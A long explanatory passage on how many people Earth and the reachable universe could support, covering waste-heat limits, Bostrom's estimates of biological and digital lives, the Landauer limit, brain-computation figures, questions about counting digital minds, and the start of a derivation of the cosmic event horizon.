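| Heat released per person | People for one degree, at 1.2 W/m² | People for one degree, at 3.3 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts (body heat alone) | 6.1 trillion | 17 trillion |
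| 580 watts (food grown in tanks) | 1.1 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 2.4 kilowatts (today's average) | 255 billion | 700 billion |
| 10 kilowatts (near the American level) | 61 billion | 170 billion |

The left-hand column of results is the better guide because it includes the effects of water vapour and ice. Leaving them out misled the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who calculated in 1975 that one degree of warming would take 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts (cited in Mullan and Haqq-Misra 2018, *Population Growth, Energy Use*), more than three times the figure in that column.

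The 100-watt row fits neither of the ways people could feed themselves on Earth. If they eat crops, their body heat comes from sunlight that plants captured, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway, so their bodies add almost nothing to Q. If they eat bacteria grown with nuclear power, Q includes all the energy used to make the food, about 580 watts of electricity per person, plus the power station's waste heat. A trillion people per degree is therefore a more realistic figure for bare survival than 6 trillion.

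The one-degree limit is a judgement about how much warming people should accept, and that warming would add to any from greenhouse gases. A much higher but more definite limit is the runaway greenhouse, in which evaporation from the oceans adds so much vapour to the air that the planet can no longer shed the heat it absorbs, and it keeps warming until the oceans are gone. According to Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, this begins in climate models when sunlight is 10% to 21% stronger than today's, which adds 24 to 50 watts of absorbed heat per square metre. At today's energy use per person, between 5 and 11 trillion people would release that much heat.

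Mullan and Haqq-Misra took 12 °C as the most warming that people could survive across the planet, and calculated that 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat would cause it. This is 43 watts per square metre, well within the range where some models predict that the oceans would boil away. Simple formulas become less reliable as the heat increases, and they overestimate how much waste heat people could safely release.

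### Three estimates in the trillions and above

In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin asked in *New Scientist* how long the world's population could keep doubling every 37 years, its rate at the time. *Time* magazine summarised his answer that year. People would first kill off land wildlife, give up meat and farm every usable field, then replace the animals of the sea with plankton, reaching 3,000 billion people in 2334. Satellite mirrors would then warm the poles for farming, allowing five times as many people. After that, people would make food from minerals and waste, including human corpses, and could number a million billion, or two per square metre.

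Heat sets Fremlin's final limit at 60 million billion people, which the population would reach after about 890 years of doubling. That is 120 people for every square metre of land and sea, living in 2,000-storey buildings beneath a sealed outer skin. Heat pumps would push their heat into the skin until it glowed orange-red. Goff (2025), in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, points out that Fremlin counted only the 100 watts each body gives off and left out the heat from the industry needed to keep everyone alive.

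The roof would glow largely because of the heat pumps, which add their own work to the heat they move. With 120 people at 100 watts each, body heat alone comes to 12,000 watts per square metre of roof. A black surface radiates that much at about 400°C, which is too cool to glow, while an orange-red surface at around 900°C radiates some 107,000 watts per square metre. An ideal pump working into a 900°C roof could remove the body heat of about 270 people per square metre, so Fremlin's figure of 120 seems plausible for less than perfect machinery.

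He was only half serious and expected people to stop long before this. He wrote that they were free to choose "at what population density we want to call a halt". His estimate is useful mainly for showing how far people can raise the heat limit if they stop caring about everything else on the planet's surface.

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, was more interested in how people might live comfortably. In *On 10^12* (1978; published in the journal *Energy* in 1979), he chose a population of a trillion and then looked for ways to supply it. Two-thirds would live in floating cities and the rest on land, at about five times the density of Holland. They would build over a tenth of the globe and leave the rest wild. Bacteria fed on hydrogen would provide the staple food, and water would come from rain and recycling. Uranium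 dissolved in the sea would last a thousand years, and Marchetti trusted engineers to use other elements as nuclear fuel after that.

Marchetti then calculated how much energy each person could use without warming the planet. Sunlight at the surface averages about 200 watts per square metre. If people raised the surface albedo by ten percentage points, it would reflect another 20 watts per square metre, and they could release 20 watts as heat instead. A trillion people would have about 500 square metres each, sea included, so each could use 10 kilowatts. Marchetti allotted 6 kilowatts to manufacturing, including half a kilowatt for food, 2 to transport, 1 to communication and 1 to heating, cooling and lighting. He also assumed that machines would become about ten times as efficient, so that 10 kilowatts would do the work of 100 in the 1970s.

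Marchetti's plan depends on raising Earth's albedo, because without added reflection, 20 watts per square metre of waste heat would warm the planet by about 17 degrees, at 1.2 watts per square metre per degree. He called the change of albedo "a very easy operation", but his own figures make it harder than that. If people cover only a tenth of the globe, replacing dark sea that reflects 10% of the light with white roofs that reflect 80%, the average albedo rises by at most seven percentage points, which would allow 7 kilowatts per person. Reaching the full 10 kilowatts would also require brightening some of the land or sea he wanted to leave wild.

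Marchetti's trillion is therefore one population that heat would allow, not a maximum. He based it on a population density he admitted was "somewhat arbitrary", then used the heat limit to work out how much energy each person could have. He thought 50 kilowatts each might be possible. If so, the same total heat would allow 5 trillion people at 10 kilowatts each.

In *Humanity's Fundamental Environmental Limits* (*Human Ecology*, 2020), Binder and three colleagues complained that estimators choose the limiting resource in advance. They instead modelled people and plants sharing the planet's water and nutrients, and used the model to find what ran short. Their abstract, as quoted by Wikenigma, gives more than 200 billion people with already demonstrated technology and tens of trillions with ideal technology. According to Goff, photosynthesis sets the limit in both cases. Plants can store at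 most about 5% of the sunlight that reaches them, and 5% of all the sunlight at Earth's surface would feed about 44 trillion people, so the higher figure is roughly what one would expect.

Waste heat is not the first limit reached in the model because the people in it eat plants, so their body heat comes from sunlight. If they also used today's 2.4 kilowatts per person from sources other than the Sun, 200 billion people would warm the planet by about 0.8 degrees. Thirty trillion would release 141 watts per square metre, at least three times the amount that starts a runaway greenhouse in most models. The estimate with present technology, 200 billion, is thus compatible with modern energy use, but the estimate with ideal technology, thirty trillion, is compatible only with people who use very little energy besides food. Binder and colleagues say that neither figure is a desirable population.

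Other estimates that start from body heat fall between these and Fremlin's. Goff describes a 2006 paper by Viorel Badescu and Richard Cathcart, who also counted 100 watts per person and got 300 to 1,700 trillion people, or up to 4,000 trillion with planet-wide heat pumps. Their figure for a maximum air temperature of 27°C is 1,300 trillion, while Mullan and Haqq-Misra's formula gives only 220 trillion at about the same temperature. Badescu and Cathcart presumably assumed that heat would leave the surface much more easily than it does through today's air.

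### When growing energy use would reach the limit

Recent writers have mostly asked when waste heat would become a limit. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, notes that the world's energy use has grown by 2–3% a year for a century. If it kept growing at 2.3%, it would rise tenfold every hundred years. Warming from waste heat would match that from greenhouse gases next century, and the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy does not expect this to happen, but uses the calculation to show that growth in energy use must end fairly soon, whatever the source of the energy. At the same growth rate, waste heat would warm the surface by one degree in about 150 years.

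Balbi and Lingam reach a similar result for slower growth. If energy use grows by 1% a year from 1800, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable in less than a thousand years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra explain that the growth rate has little effect on the size of the limit, because a given amount of warming always corresponds to the same power, however long people take to reach it.

Abbot and Malani, a climate scientist and an economist, dispute the dates. Energy use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020. They attribute this to annual growth of 1.54% in population and 1.73% in income per person, partly offset by a 1.2% annual rise in income per unit of energy. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and it would take well over a thousand years to reach a runaway greenhouse. If income per person also grew by no more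 than 1.2% a year, energy use would stop growing and the planet would never reach the limit.

That last case requires efficiency gains of 1.2% a year for a thousand years, which would multiply income per unit of energy by about 150,000. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. People could still spend more of their income on things that take little energy, such as counselling or fine art, but he doubts that food and materials could shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy. Abbot and Malani's argument is better supported for the next few centuries than for the next thousand years.

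At the populations demographers expect, waste heat limits energy use per person long before it limits the number of people. With 10 billion people, one degree of warming allows 61 kilowatts each, about 25 times today's average. Food and travel could hardly use that much, but computers might. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity at 1.5% in 2024, with demand growing at about 15% a year, and project that by 2050 AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined. If all energy use grew that fast, the planet would reach boiling point in under 70 years instead of three centuries or more. It is hard to imagine anyone building power stations at that rate for so long, but the example shows that energy use per person has no natural limit once machines use most of the energy. A given amount of heat could therefore support a much smaller population than the table suggests.

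### Ways round the limit

The simplest way to avoid adding heat is to use sunlight, since the ground would have absorbed most of it anyway. Solar panels still add some, because they are usually darker than the ground beneath them. Suppose that a panel reflects a fraction Aₚ of the light and turns a fraction η into electricity, and that the ground it covers used to reflect a fraction A. For each watt of electricity, the extra heat is

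(A − Aₚ) ÷ η

Balbi and Lingam consider an ideal solar panel, which absorbs all the sunlight that hits it and turns it all into electricity. On a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight, this panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies. A more realistic panel, which reflects 10% of the light and converts 20% into electricity, adds one watt of heat per watt supplied if it covers pale ground that reflected 30%. The same panel floating on the sea, which reflects only about 10%, adds no heat.

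Solar power in the right places removes the heat limit, but the amount of sunlight then becomes the limit. Sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 20% of it and cover a tenth of the globe would supply about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is enough for 850 billion people at today's average power use per person, or 200 billion at 10 kilowatts each. People could increase the sunlight only by using mirrors to bring more from space, and the extra light would warm the planet like any other added heat.

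People could also block sunlight, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or putting shades in orbit between Earth and the Sun. Each watt blocked would allow a watt of waste heat, which is Marchetti's method on a larger scale. Abbot and Malani object that even blocking all sunlight would only slightly delay the limit. The delay would be about a century if energy use grew by 2.3% a year. This is a strong objection if growth never stops, but a population that settles at a steady size could rely on this shielding for as long as somebody maintained it.

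Blocking sunlight would let people release more waste heat without warming the planet, but they cannot block more than the 238 watts per square metre that Earth now absorbs. If they blocked all of it, they could release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts at today's temperature. They would then need lamps for every plant and a power source other than the Sun.

They might then try to thin the greenhouse gases, so that more of the surface's own radiation escaped. A surface at 15°C can radiate at most 390 watts per square metre, however clear the air. Reaching even that would mean removing nearly all the water vapour above the oceans, which does not seem possible while the oceans are there. These steps give the following populations:

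| What people accept or build | Heat they may release | People at 2.4 kW | People at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| One degree of warming | 6 × 10¹⁴ W | 255 billion | 6.1 trillion |
| Warming to the edge of a runaway greenhouse | 1.2–2.6 × 10¹⁶ W | 5–11 trillion | 120–260 trillion |
| No sunlight, today's air and temperature | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 51 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| No sunlight, air that traps no heat | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ W | 83 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

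Fremlin's sealed planet could hold more people than the number in the last row of the table because its radiating surface is far hotter than the people under it. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a roof at 900°C sheds about 270 times as much heat as a surface at 15°C. The roof has to stay solid, so the strength of its materials would set the next limit, and the population would still be finite.

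Moving industry off the planet seems to avoid the problem more completely. Abbot and Malani say the waste-heat argument would not apply to a civilisation that had spread beyond Earth, and that sending power generation and industry into space might be enough even if everyone still lived on Earth. Balbi and Lingam add that factories could go to lifeless worlds, where the extra heat would harm no one.

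The heat of the people themselves and of anything they ran at home would remain on Earth. The 100-watt figure applies here because the food would arrive ready-made, but delivering it would add more heat. A person eats about 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, and each kilogram dropped from a low orbit releases some 33 megajoules as heat as it slows down in the air. This would add about 230 watts per person, twice the energy in the food. Food from much further away would add about 435 watts, and growing the bacteria on Earth would be nearly as good. A cable that lowered cargo slowly and recovered its energy would avoid this, but nobody knows how to make one strong enough.

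Each of these escapes changes a number in the heat balance, but the balance still applies. The nitrogen limit stopped mattering when the Haber process opened a large enough new supply, but no discovery could remove the heat limit that way without overturning thermodynamics. As Kümmel (2024) puts it in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, nothing happens in the world without energy conversion and the production of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, and Earth has to export the entropy its inhabitants produce.

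For people living on an open surface at about today's temperature, the table's last row, 2,000 trillion people at 100 watts each, is as close to a hard ceiling as any estimate for Earth. It is of little use for planning because it assumes conditions that people would not want and probably could not achieve. If people keep sunlight, oceans and today's energy use, the ceiling is in the hundreds of billions, and it changes with how much warming they accept and how much power each person uses. The least flexible input is the 100 watts a human body needs to stay alive, and even that would not apply to a digital person, a mind running on computer hardware.

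## Bostrom's estimates for biological and digital populations among the stars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated how many people could live among the stars with biological bodies, and how many could live there as computer programs, which would need electricity for computing instead of food. His calculations follow the formula N = S × e ÷ d. For digital people, N is the number a star could support at once, S is the star's power output, e is the number of operations a computer performs per joule, and d is the number of operations a mind needs per second.

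### The calculation in "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each century that people delay settling other stars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives or more, based on the rate at which entropy rises in our part of the universe. His figure assumes that a civilisation could use all the order lost as entropy rises, and no known technology comes close to that. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he considered only machines that engineers had already argued, in some detail, were feasible.

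Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies about 100 million light years across that includes the Milky Way. He left out the rest of the universe because someone else is more likely to have already settled part of a larger region. He based the digital estimate on a computer design by the programmer Robert Bradbury, in which a planet-sized mass of machinery runs on a star's light. He based the biological estimate on 10 billion people living around an average star, a figure he simply assumed.

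| Step | Digital persons | People with bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Operations per second from one star | 10⁴² | |
| Operations per second for one brain | 10¹⁷ | |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Standing population | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The number of lives lost in a century equals the standing population because a life lasts about a century. Bostrom rounded the digital figure up to 10²⁹ lives lost per second. He thought that simulating surroundings realistic enough to live in would take little computing power beyond that needed to simulate the brain.

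Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed, even though his estimates seem to be a reason to hurry. Suppose the settled stars would hold N people for T years. A delay of D years loses N × D years of life, while a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of ever settling them gains 0.01 × N × T. The two are equal when D is 1% of T, so if T is a billion years, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 10 million years. N cancels out, so the conclusion is the same for 10²³ people as for 10³⁸. Bostrom therefore did not need precise inputs, and he wrote that only the hugeness of the numbers mattered.

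The advice depends on which lives count. If only people who exist now or will exist anyway count, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, and the unborn population of the supercluster would add nothing to the loss. Bostrom accepted this, but argued that settling the stars might still matter on this view if there was even a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive to benefit.

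### The estimate in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom extended this estimate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage posted on the internet forum LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. He counted total lives instead of lives lost per century, and included all the stars that spacecraft could reach before cosmic expansion carried the rest out of range. He estimated that craft travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2 × 10²⁰ stars, and craft travelling at half the speed of light could reach 6 × 10¹⁸.

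For people with bodies, he assumed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or that settlers could make so. His notes support this with a rough calculation. About 23% of nearby stars are fairly similar to the Sun, and perhaps a third of those have a rocky planet at the right distance, which makes 7.6% before counting the planets of smaller stars. Each habitable planet then holds a billion people for a billion years, or ten million lifetimes of a century each:

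2 × 10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10³⁵

Bostrom estimated around 10³⁵ biological lives, which he thought was a great underestimate. Settlers could take apart uninhabitable planets and build Earth-like ones from the material, which would multiply the total by about a hundred. Or they could build O'Neill cylinders, rotating habitats that the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s, in which people live on the inner surface and the spin substitutes for gravity. That would raise the total to perhaps 10⁴³. The estimate thus varies by a factor of 100 million depending on the habitats, even though the people are biological in every case.

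For digital persons, he imagined a shell of solar collectors round every star, known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The steps are:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Power from one star like the Sun | 10²⁶ watts |
| Operations per second from one star | 10⁴⁷ |
| Operations per second from all reachable stars | 10⁶⁷ |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds (32 billion years) |
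| Operations in total | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations per second for one brain emulation | 10¹⁸ |
| Operations for a life of 100 years | 10²⁷ |
| Total lives | 10⁵⁸ |

An emulation is a program that copies the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, an emulated life of a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which gives about 6 × 10⁵⁷ lives before rounding. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) repeat the figures of 10³⁵ biological and 10⁵⁸ digital lives in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, treats them as the nearest precedent for his own estimate.

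### The Landauer limit

The step from 10²⁶ watts to 10⁴⁷ operations a second relies on the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the bit by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat equal to kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, that is

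1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle. Bostrom noted that some people still dispute the principle's foundations. In 2012 a group in Lyon tested it by using laser light to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two positions, which served as a bit. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released came closer to Landauer's minimum but did not fall below it.

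Bostrom's calculation treats one operation as one erased bit, which raises his estimate of the digital population. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has thousands of logic gates, and most of them discard information each time they operate. If a brain needs 10¹⁸ multiplications a second, the digital population could be a thousand times smaller than he estimates.

Bostrom's total leaves out two possibilities that would make it larger. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and engineers could in principle build reversible computers, which undo their intermediate steps instead of erasing them and so have no minimum energy per operation. The limit also falls in proportion to temperature, so a civilisation could do more computation with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool.

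Something other than energy might set the limit. Sandberg's review of the limits on very large computers also lists memory density, switching speed, gravity, waste heat and communication delays. Memory is not the first limit reached. At one bit per connection between neurons, a brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits, so the 10²⁹ minds around one star would need 10⁴⁴ bits. At a thousand atoms per bit, that would take a mass of silicon about 6% that of the Moon. Waste heat is harder to deal with. A shell that radiates the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin must have a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a signal would take 28 minutes to cross it. This delay would hardly affect separate minds that each occupied a small part of the shell, but a single mind spread across it would think very slowly.

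### Where the factor of 10²³ comes from

The two estimates for the reachable universe use the same stars, so it is tempting to conclude that digital persons are 10²³ times thriftier than people with bodies. Most of the gap has another source. At 100 watts each, the billion people on a habitable planet use 10¹¹ watts, almost nothing beside the output of the star. Breaking the gap into its parts gives:

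| | People with bodies | Digital persons | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stars in use | one in ten | all | 10 |
| Length of time | 1 billion years | 32 billion years | 32 |
| Power that people use at each star | 10¹¹ watts | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power per person | 100 watts | about 4 milliwatts | 26,000 |

The product is 3 × 10²², which becomes 10²³ when both totals are rounded. The lower energy need per person accounts for a factor of only 26,000. The remaining factor of about 10¹⁸ comes from assuming that digital persons would use far more of each star's energy, around more stars, for longer.

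In Bostrom's 2003 figures, the power needed per person hardly differs between the biological and digital populations. Sharing the Sun's output among 10²⁵ digital people gives each of them 38 watts, about twice what a human brain uses and a little over a third of what a human body uses. Nearly the whole gap between 10¹⁰ biological and 10²⁵ digital people per star arises because Bostrom let the digital population use all the starlight and the biological population one part in 380 trillion of it.

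A fairer comparison would give both populations the same power. At Marchetti's 10 kilowatts each, the Sun's output would support 4 × 10²² people with bodies, about 2.6 million times fewer than Bostrom's 10²⁹ digital persons. These people would run short of material before they ran short of power. Dividing up the Earth would give each of them about 160 kilograms, and dividing up all the planets of the Solar System would give each 70 tonnes, most of it hydrogen and helium. A habitat needs many tonnes of structure, air, water and shielding for each resident. Power therefore limits the number of digital persons, while matter probably limits the number of people with bodies living in space. Digital persons have an advantage partly because they need less power and partly because they need very little matter. Bostrom's two totals mix both effects with a difference in how hard he assumed each civilisation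 would work to fill space.

### How much computing a brain needs

The number of operations a mind needs each second, d, has to be estimated because neurons do not perform operations in a computer's sense. The usual method is to count the brain's parts. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an article on a website co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 100 operations per connection per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. This may be too high, because human brains may use that power wastefully, or too low, because 100 operations a second may not be enough to reproduce what one connection does.

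The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated how much computing a program needs to match the retina at detecting edges and movement. He scaled that up to the size of the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second. Joe Carlsmith compared several such methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, with the right software, to perform tasks as well as a brain does.

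Copying a brain could take much more computing power than matching its performance. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at increasing levels of detail. A network of simple model neurons that fire in the right pattern takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the figure used in *Superintelligence*. Following the electrical activity along the branches of each neuron takes about 10²², and including the chemistry of its metabolism raises the total to about 10²⁵.

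| Operations per second | Basis | Power at the Landauer limit | Total lives from 10⁸⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, from the retina | 0.3 microwatts | 10⁶² |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, matching the brain's tasks | 3 microwatts | 10⁶¹ |
| 10¹⁶ | Arbital, counting connections | 29 microwatts | 10⁶⁰ |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom, in 2003 | 0.3 milliwatts | 10⁵⁹ |
| 10¹⁸ | Simple model neurons | 2.9 milliwatts | 10⁵⁸ |
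| 10²² | Electrical detail in each neuron | 29 watts | 10⁵⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | Chemical detail as well | 29 kilowatts | 10⁵¹ |

The estimates of d differ by a factor of 100 billion. At 10²² operations a second, a digital person would use more power than the 20 watts used by the brain it copies, even on a perfect computer at room temperature. Digital persons would therefore use less power than brains only if they could leave out nearly all of the brain's physical detail. That is plausible, since much of a neuron's chemistry serves to keep it alive, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any level of detail, so nobody knows how much can be left out.

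### The same division for Earth alone

In a 2023 review of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that Earth alone could support about 10¹⁷ simulated workers. The planet absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so if the workers shared all of it, each would have about one watt.

The 2025 expert forecasts on digital minds, which Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad collected, include a more cautious assumption, that such minds would be about as energy-efficient as humans. That leaves the population where the heat limit for people put it, at about 1,200 trillion. Spreading the same sunlight over other levels of need gives:

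| Power per digital person | Basis | Population on Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 17 megawatts | The supercomputer El Capitan, 10¹⁸ operations per second | 7 billion |
| 100 watts | A human body | 1,200 trillion |
| 20 watts | A human brain | 6,000 trillion |
| 1 watt | Implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's figure | 120,000 trillion |
| 2.9 milliwatts | The Landauer limit, 10¹⁸ operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

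El Capitan, which began work in California in 2024, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ precise arithmetic operations a second on 30 megawatts. At that efficiency, with *Superintelligence*'s figure for the brain, all the sunlight Earth absorbs would run fewer people than live here now, and the present population uses only a tiny fraction of that energy. Each of El Capitan's operations uses about six billion times the Landauer limit. The chips that AI companies use are more efficient because they work with less precise numbers. The Nvidia H100, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of these less precise operations a second on 700 watts. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for a mind, running each worker on one watt would require chips 700 times as efficient, a far smaller improvement than Bostrom's calculation needs. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is thus an ambitious but reasonable projection of what engineering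 might achieve, while reaching 4 × 10¹⁹ would require machines close to the limit of physics.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would then use 1/120 as much energy as a human, or about 0.8 watts if the human uses 100, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's value. Shulman and Bostrom offer this only as a supposition, to ask what fairness would require if it were true.

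### Whether a program is anyone

The digital figures above all depend on the assumption that anything performing enough operations of the right kind is a person. If running a program, however faithful, does not produce experience, these digital populations may contain no people. The philosopher John Searle compared expecting a program to produce a mind with expecting a computer model of digestion to digest a pizza.

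David Chalmers gives the best-known argument on the other side. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and at every stage they sincerely report vivid colours and sharp pains. If their experience disappeared, it would either fade without their noticing or vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that the experience stays. A defender of Searle can reply that chips may not be able to do everything that matters in a neuron. The argument also supports experience only in programs that copy a brain part by part, not in systems that merely match its performance, so anyone who relies on it should use the larger values of d, which give smaller populations.

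Another reply to the doubt about whether programs have experience is to multiply the number of digital lives by the probability that they do. Even at one chance in a million, the expected number is 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁵² lives, vastly more than the 10³⁵ biological ones. This may be a sound way to make a decision, but it gives a poor estimate of capacity. The number of digital persons is near 10⁵⁸ if programs have experience and zero if they do not, so the doubt does not make 10⁵² a possible total. Since the number could be zero, 10⁵⁸ cannot be a lower bound, although Bostrom writes "at least" and calls his assumptions about computers "quite conservative". Those assumptions leave out reversible and colder computing, which is conservative, but they also require machines billions of times as efficient as today's.

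Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably built AI could be conscious, and point out that on some accounts a being can matter morally without being conscious. A program might have goals and preferences in the sense that they explain its behaviour. Counting beings by their preferences avoids the question of whether they have experiences, but it makes the resources needed per person almost meaningless. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a digital thermostat, which on some ways of weighing preferences would count for as much as a complicated mind. Bostrom and colleagues find it "quite unclear" how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it has some sentience that matters morally.

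### Counting minds that copy, speed up and merge

Even if programs have experience, the number of lives depends on where one life stops and another begins. For humans, birth and death mark these points. A digital mind could start as an adult copy of another and end when its owner needs the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push owners towards deleting older minds and immediately running the newest edition in their place. The 10²⁷ operations that Bostrom allots to a life of 100 years could also run 36,500 copies for a day each, raising the estimate from 10⁵⁸ lives to nearly 4 × 10⁶². If each mind instead lived a million years, the same computing would give 10⁵⁴ lives.

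Total years of life vary less than population, and all these cases come to about 10⁶⁰ years lived at the speed of a human mind. Running minds faster also leaves that total about the same. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks tick millions of times as fast as neurons fire, and that the economist Robin Hanson expects a doubling of speed to take roughly a doubling of hardware. A star that runs 10²⁹ minds at human speed could therefore run 10²⁶ minds a thousand times as fast. Each would get a thousand years of thought in every calendar year, so the total life-years would not change.

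Counting years of life does not settle how to count duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. A program in a fixed virtual world would do exactly the same thing every time, so an operator could run one happy life a billion times. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that two identical brains in identical states contain twice as much experience as one. Builders could satisfy people who disagree by making the lives differ, and 193 yes-or-no differences are enough to make 10⁵⁸ lives distinct. But if a repeated life adds nothing, it is hard to believe that the same life with one trivial change adds a whole person.

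Minds that merge are even harder to count. If a thousand copies of a worker each do a year's work and then combine their memories, they could be counted as a thousand people, or as one person who did a thousand years' work in a year. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that agents able to swap memories and skills might form a "functional soup" instead of a society of separate people. One reader of *How big is the cosmic endowment* objects that its calculation relies on small, short-lived, separate creatures, and asks how to compare them with a swarm whose members have no clear identity.

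The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because a state that gives digital minds the vote has to count them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that under one person, one vote, a mind could copy itself to win elections. They discuss splitting each original voter's vote among its copies and descendants, and Hanson's proposal to give faster minds more votes. If a mind running at human speed makes 999 copies of itself at the same speed, they have 1,000 votes under one person, one vote and under Hanson's proposal, but one vote between them if copies share the original's vote. A single mind running a thousand times as fast has one vote under one person, one vote, and could have a thousand under Hanson's proposal.

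In the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on this subject, Pablo (2022) modestly defends Bostrom's figures, arguing that they use humans as a unit only for convenience and assume nothing about which beings matter morally. This is a good way to read them. On this reading, 10⁵⁸ measures computing in units of one human life, much as horsepower measures an engine's power. This answers the objection about copies and swarms, but it means the figure is no longer an estimate of population.

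### The least a person could need

Biologists can measure the minimum energy a human body needs, but no one has found a minimum for digital persons. Reversible computing would lower the energy they need, but a mind with a finite memory must eventually erase old information to store new information. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about two bits a second. A mind that erased only that much would need 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts at room temperature, 5 × 10¹⁷ times less than the 2.9 milliwatts in Bostrom's calculation. Any real machine would use much more, because correcting errors also erases bits, but nobody knows how much more.

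Minds could also be smaller than human ones. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars. If such beings count as people whose lives go well, the population a star could support would depend mainly on how simple a mind can be and still count. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting human brain emulations that live for 100 years. That is a reasonable choice, but his estimate of 10⁵⁸ holds only for people of that kind.

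## How much of the universe can be reached

Bostrom's totals of 10³⁵ biological and 10⁵⁸ digital lives depend on the number of stars that spacecraft could reach. That number is finite if space keeps expanding ever faster, as most cosmologists expect. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and nothing leaving Earth today could reach most of the ones that telescopes can see.

### The event horizon

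Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor, a(t), which is the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time t divided by the distance between them today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when that distance has doubled. Planets, stars and close groups of galaxies do not expand with space, because gravity and other forces hold them together.

In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, a flash sent from Earth advances by only c dt ÷ a(t), because space has stretched since it set out. Adding up these steps from now until the end of time gives the furthest distance that light can ever cover on the map:

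D = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to infinity

The sphere of radius D around us is called the event horizon, and the space inside it is the reachable universe. Whether D is finite depends on how a(t) grows. If the expansion is exponential at a rate H, then a(t) = e^(Ht), with t counted from today, and

D = c ∫ e^(−Ht) dt = c/H

The light never stops, but in each successive billion years it covers less comoving distance (distance with the expansion of space factored out), so the total comoving distance it can ever cover is finite.

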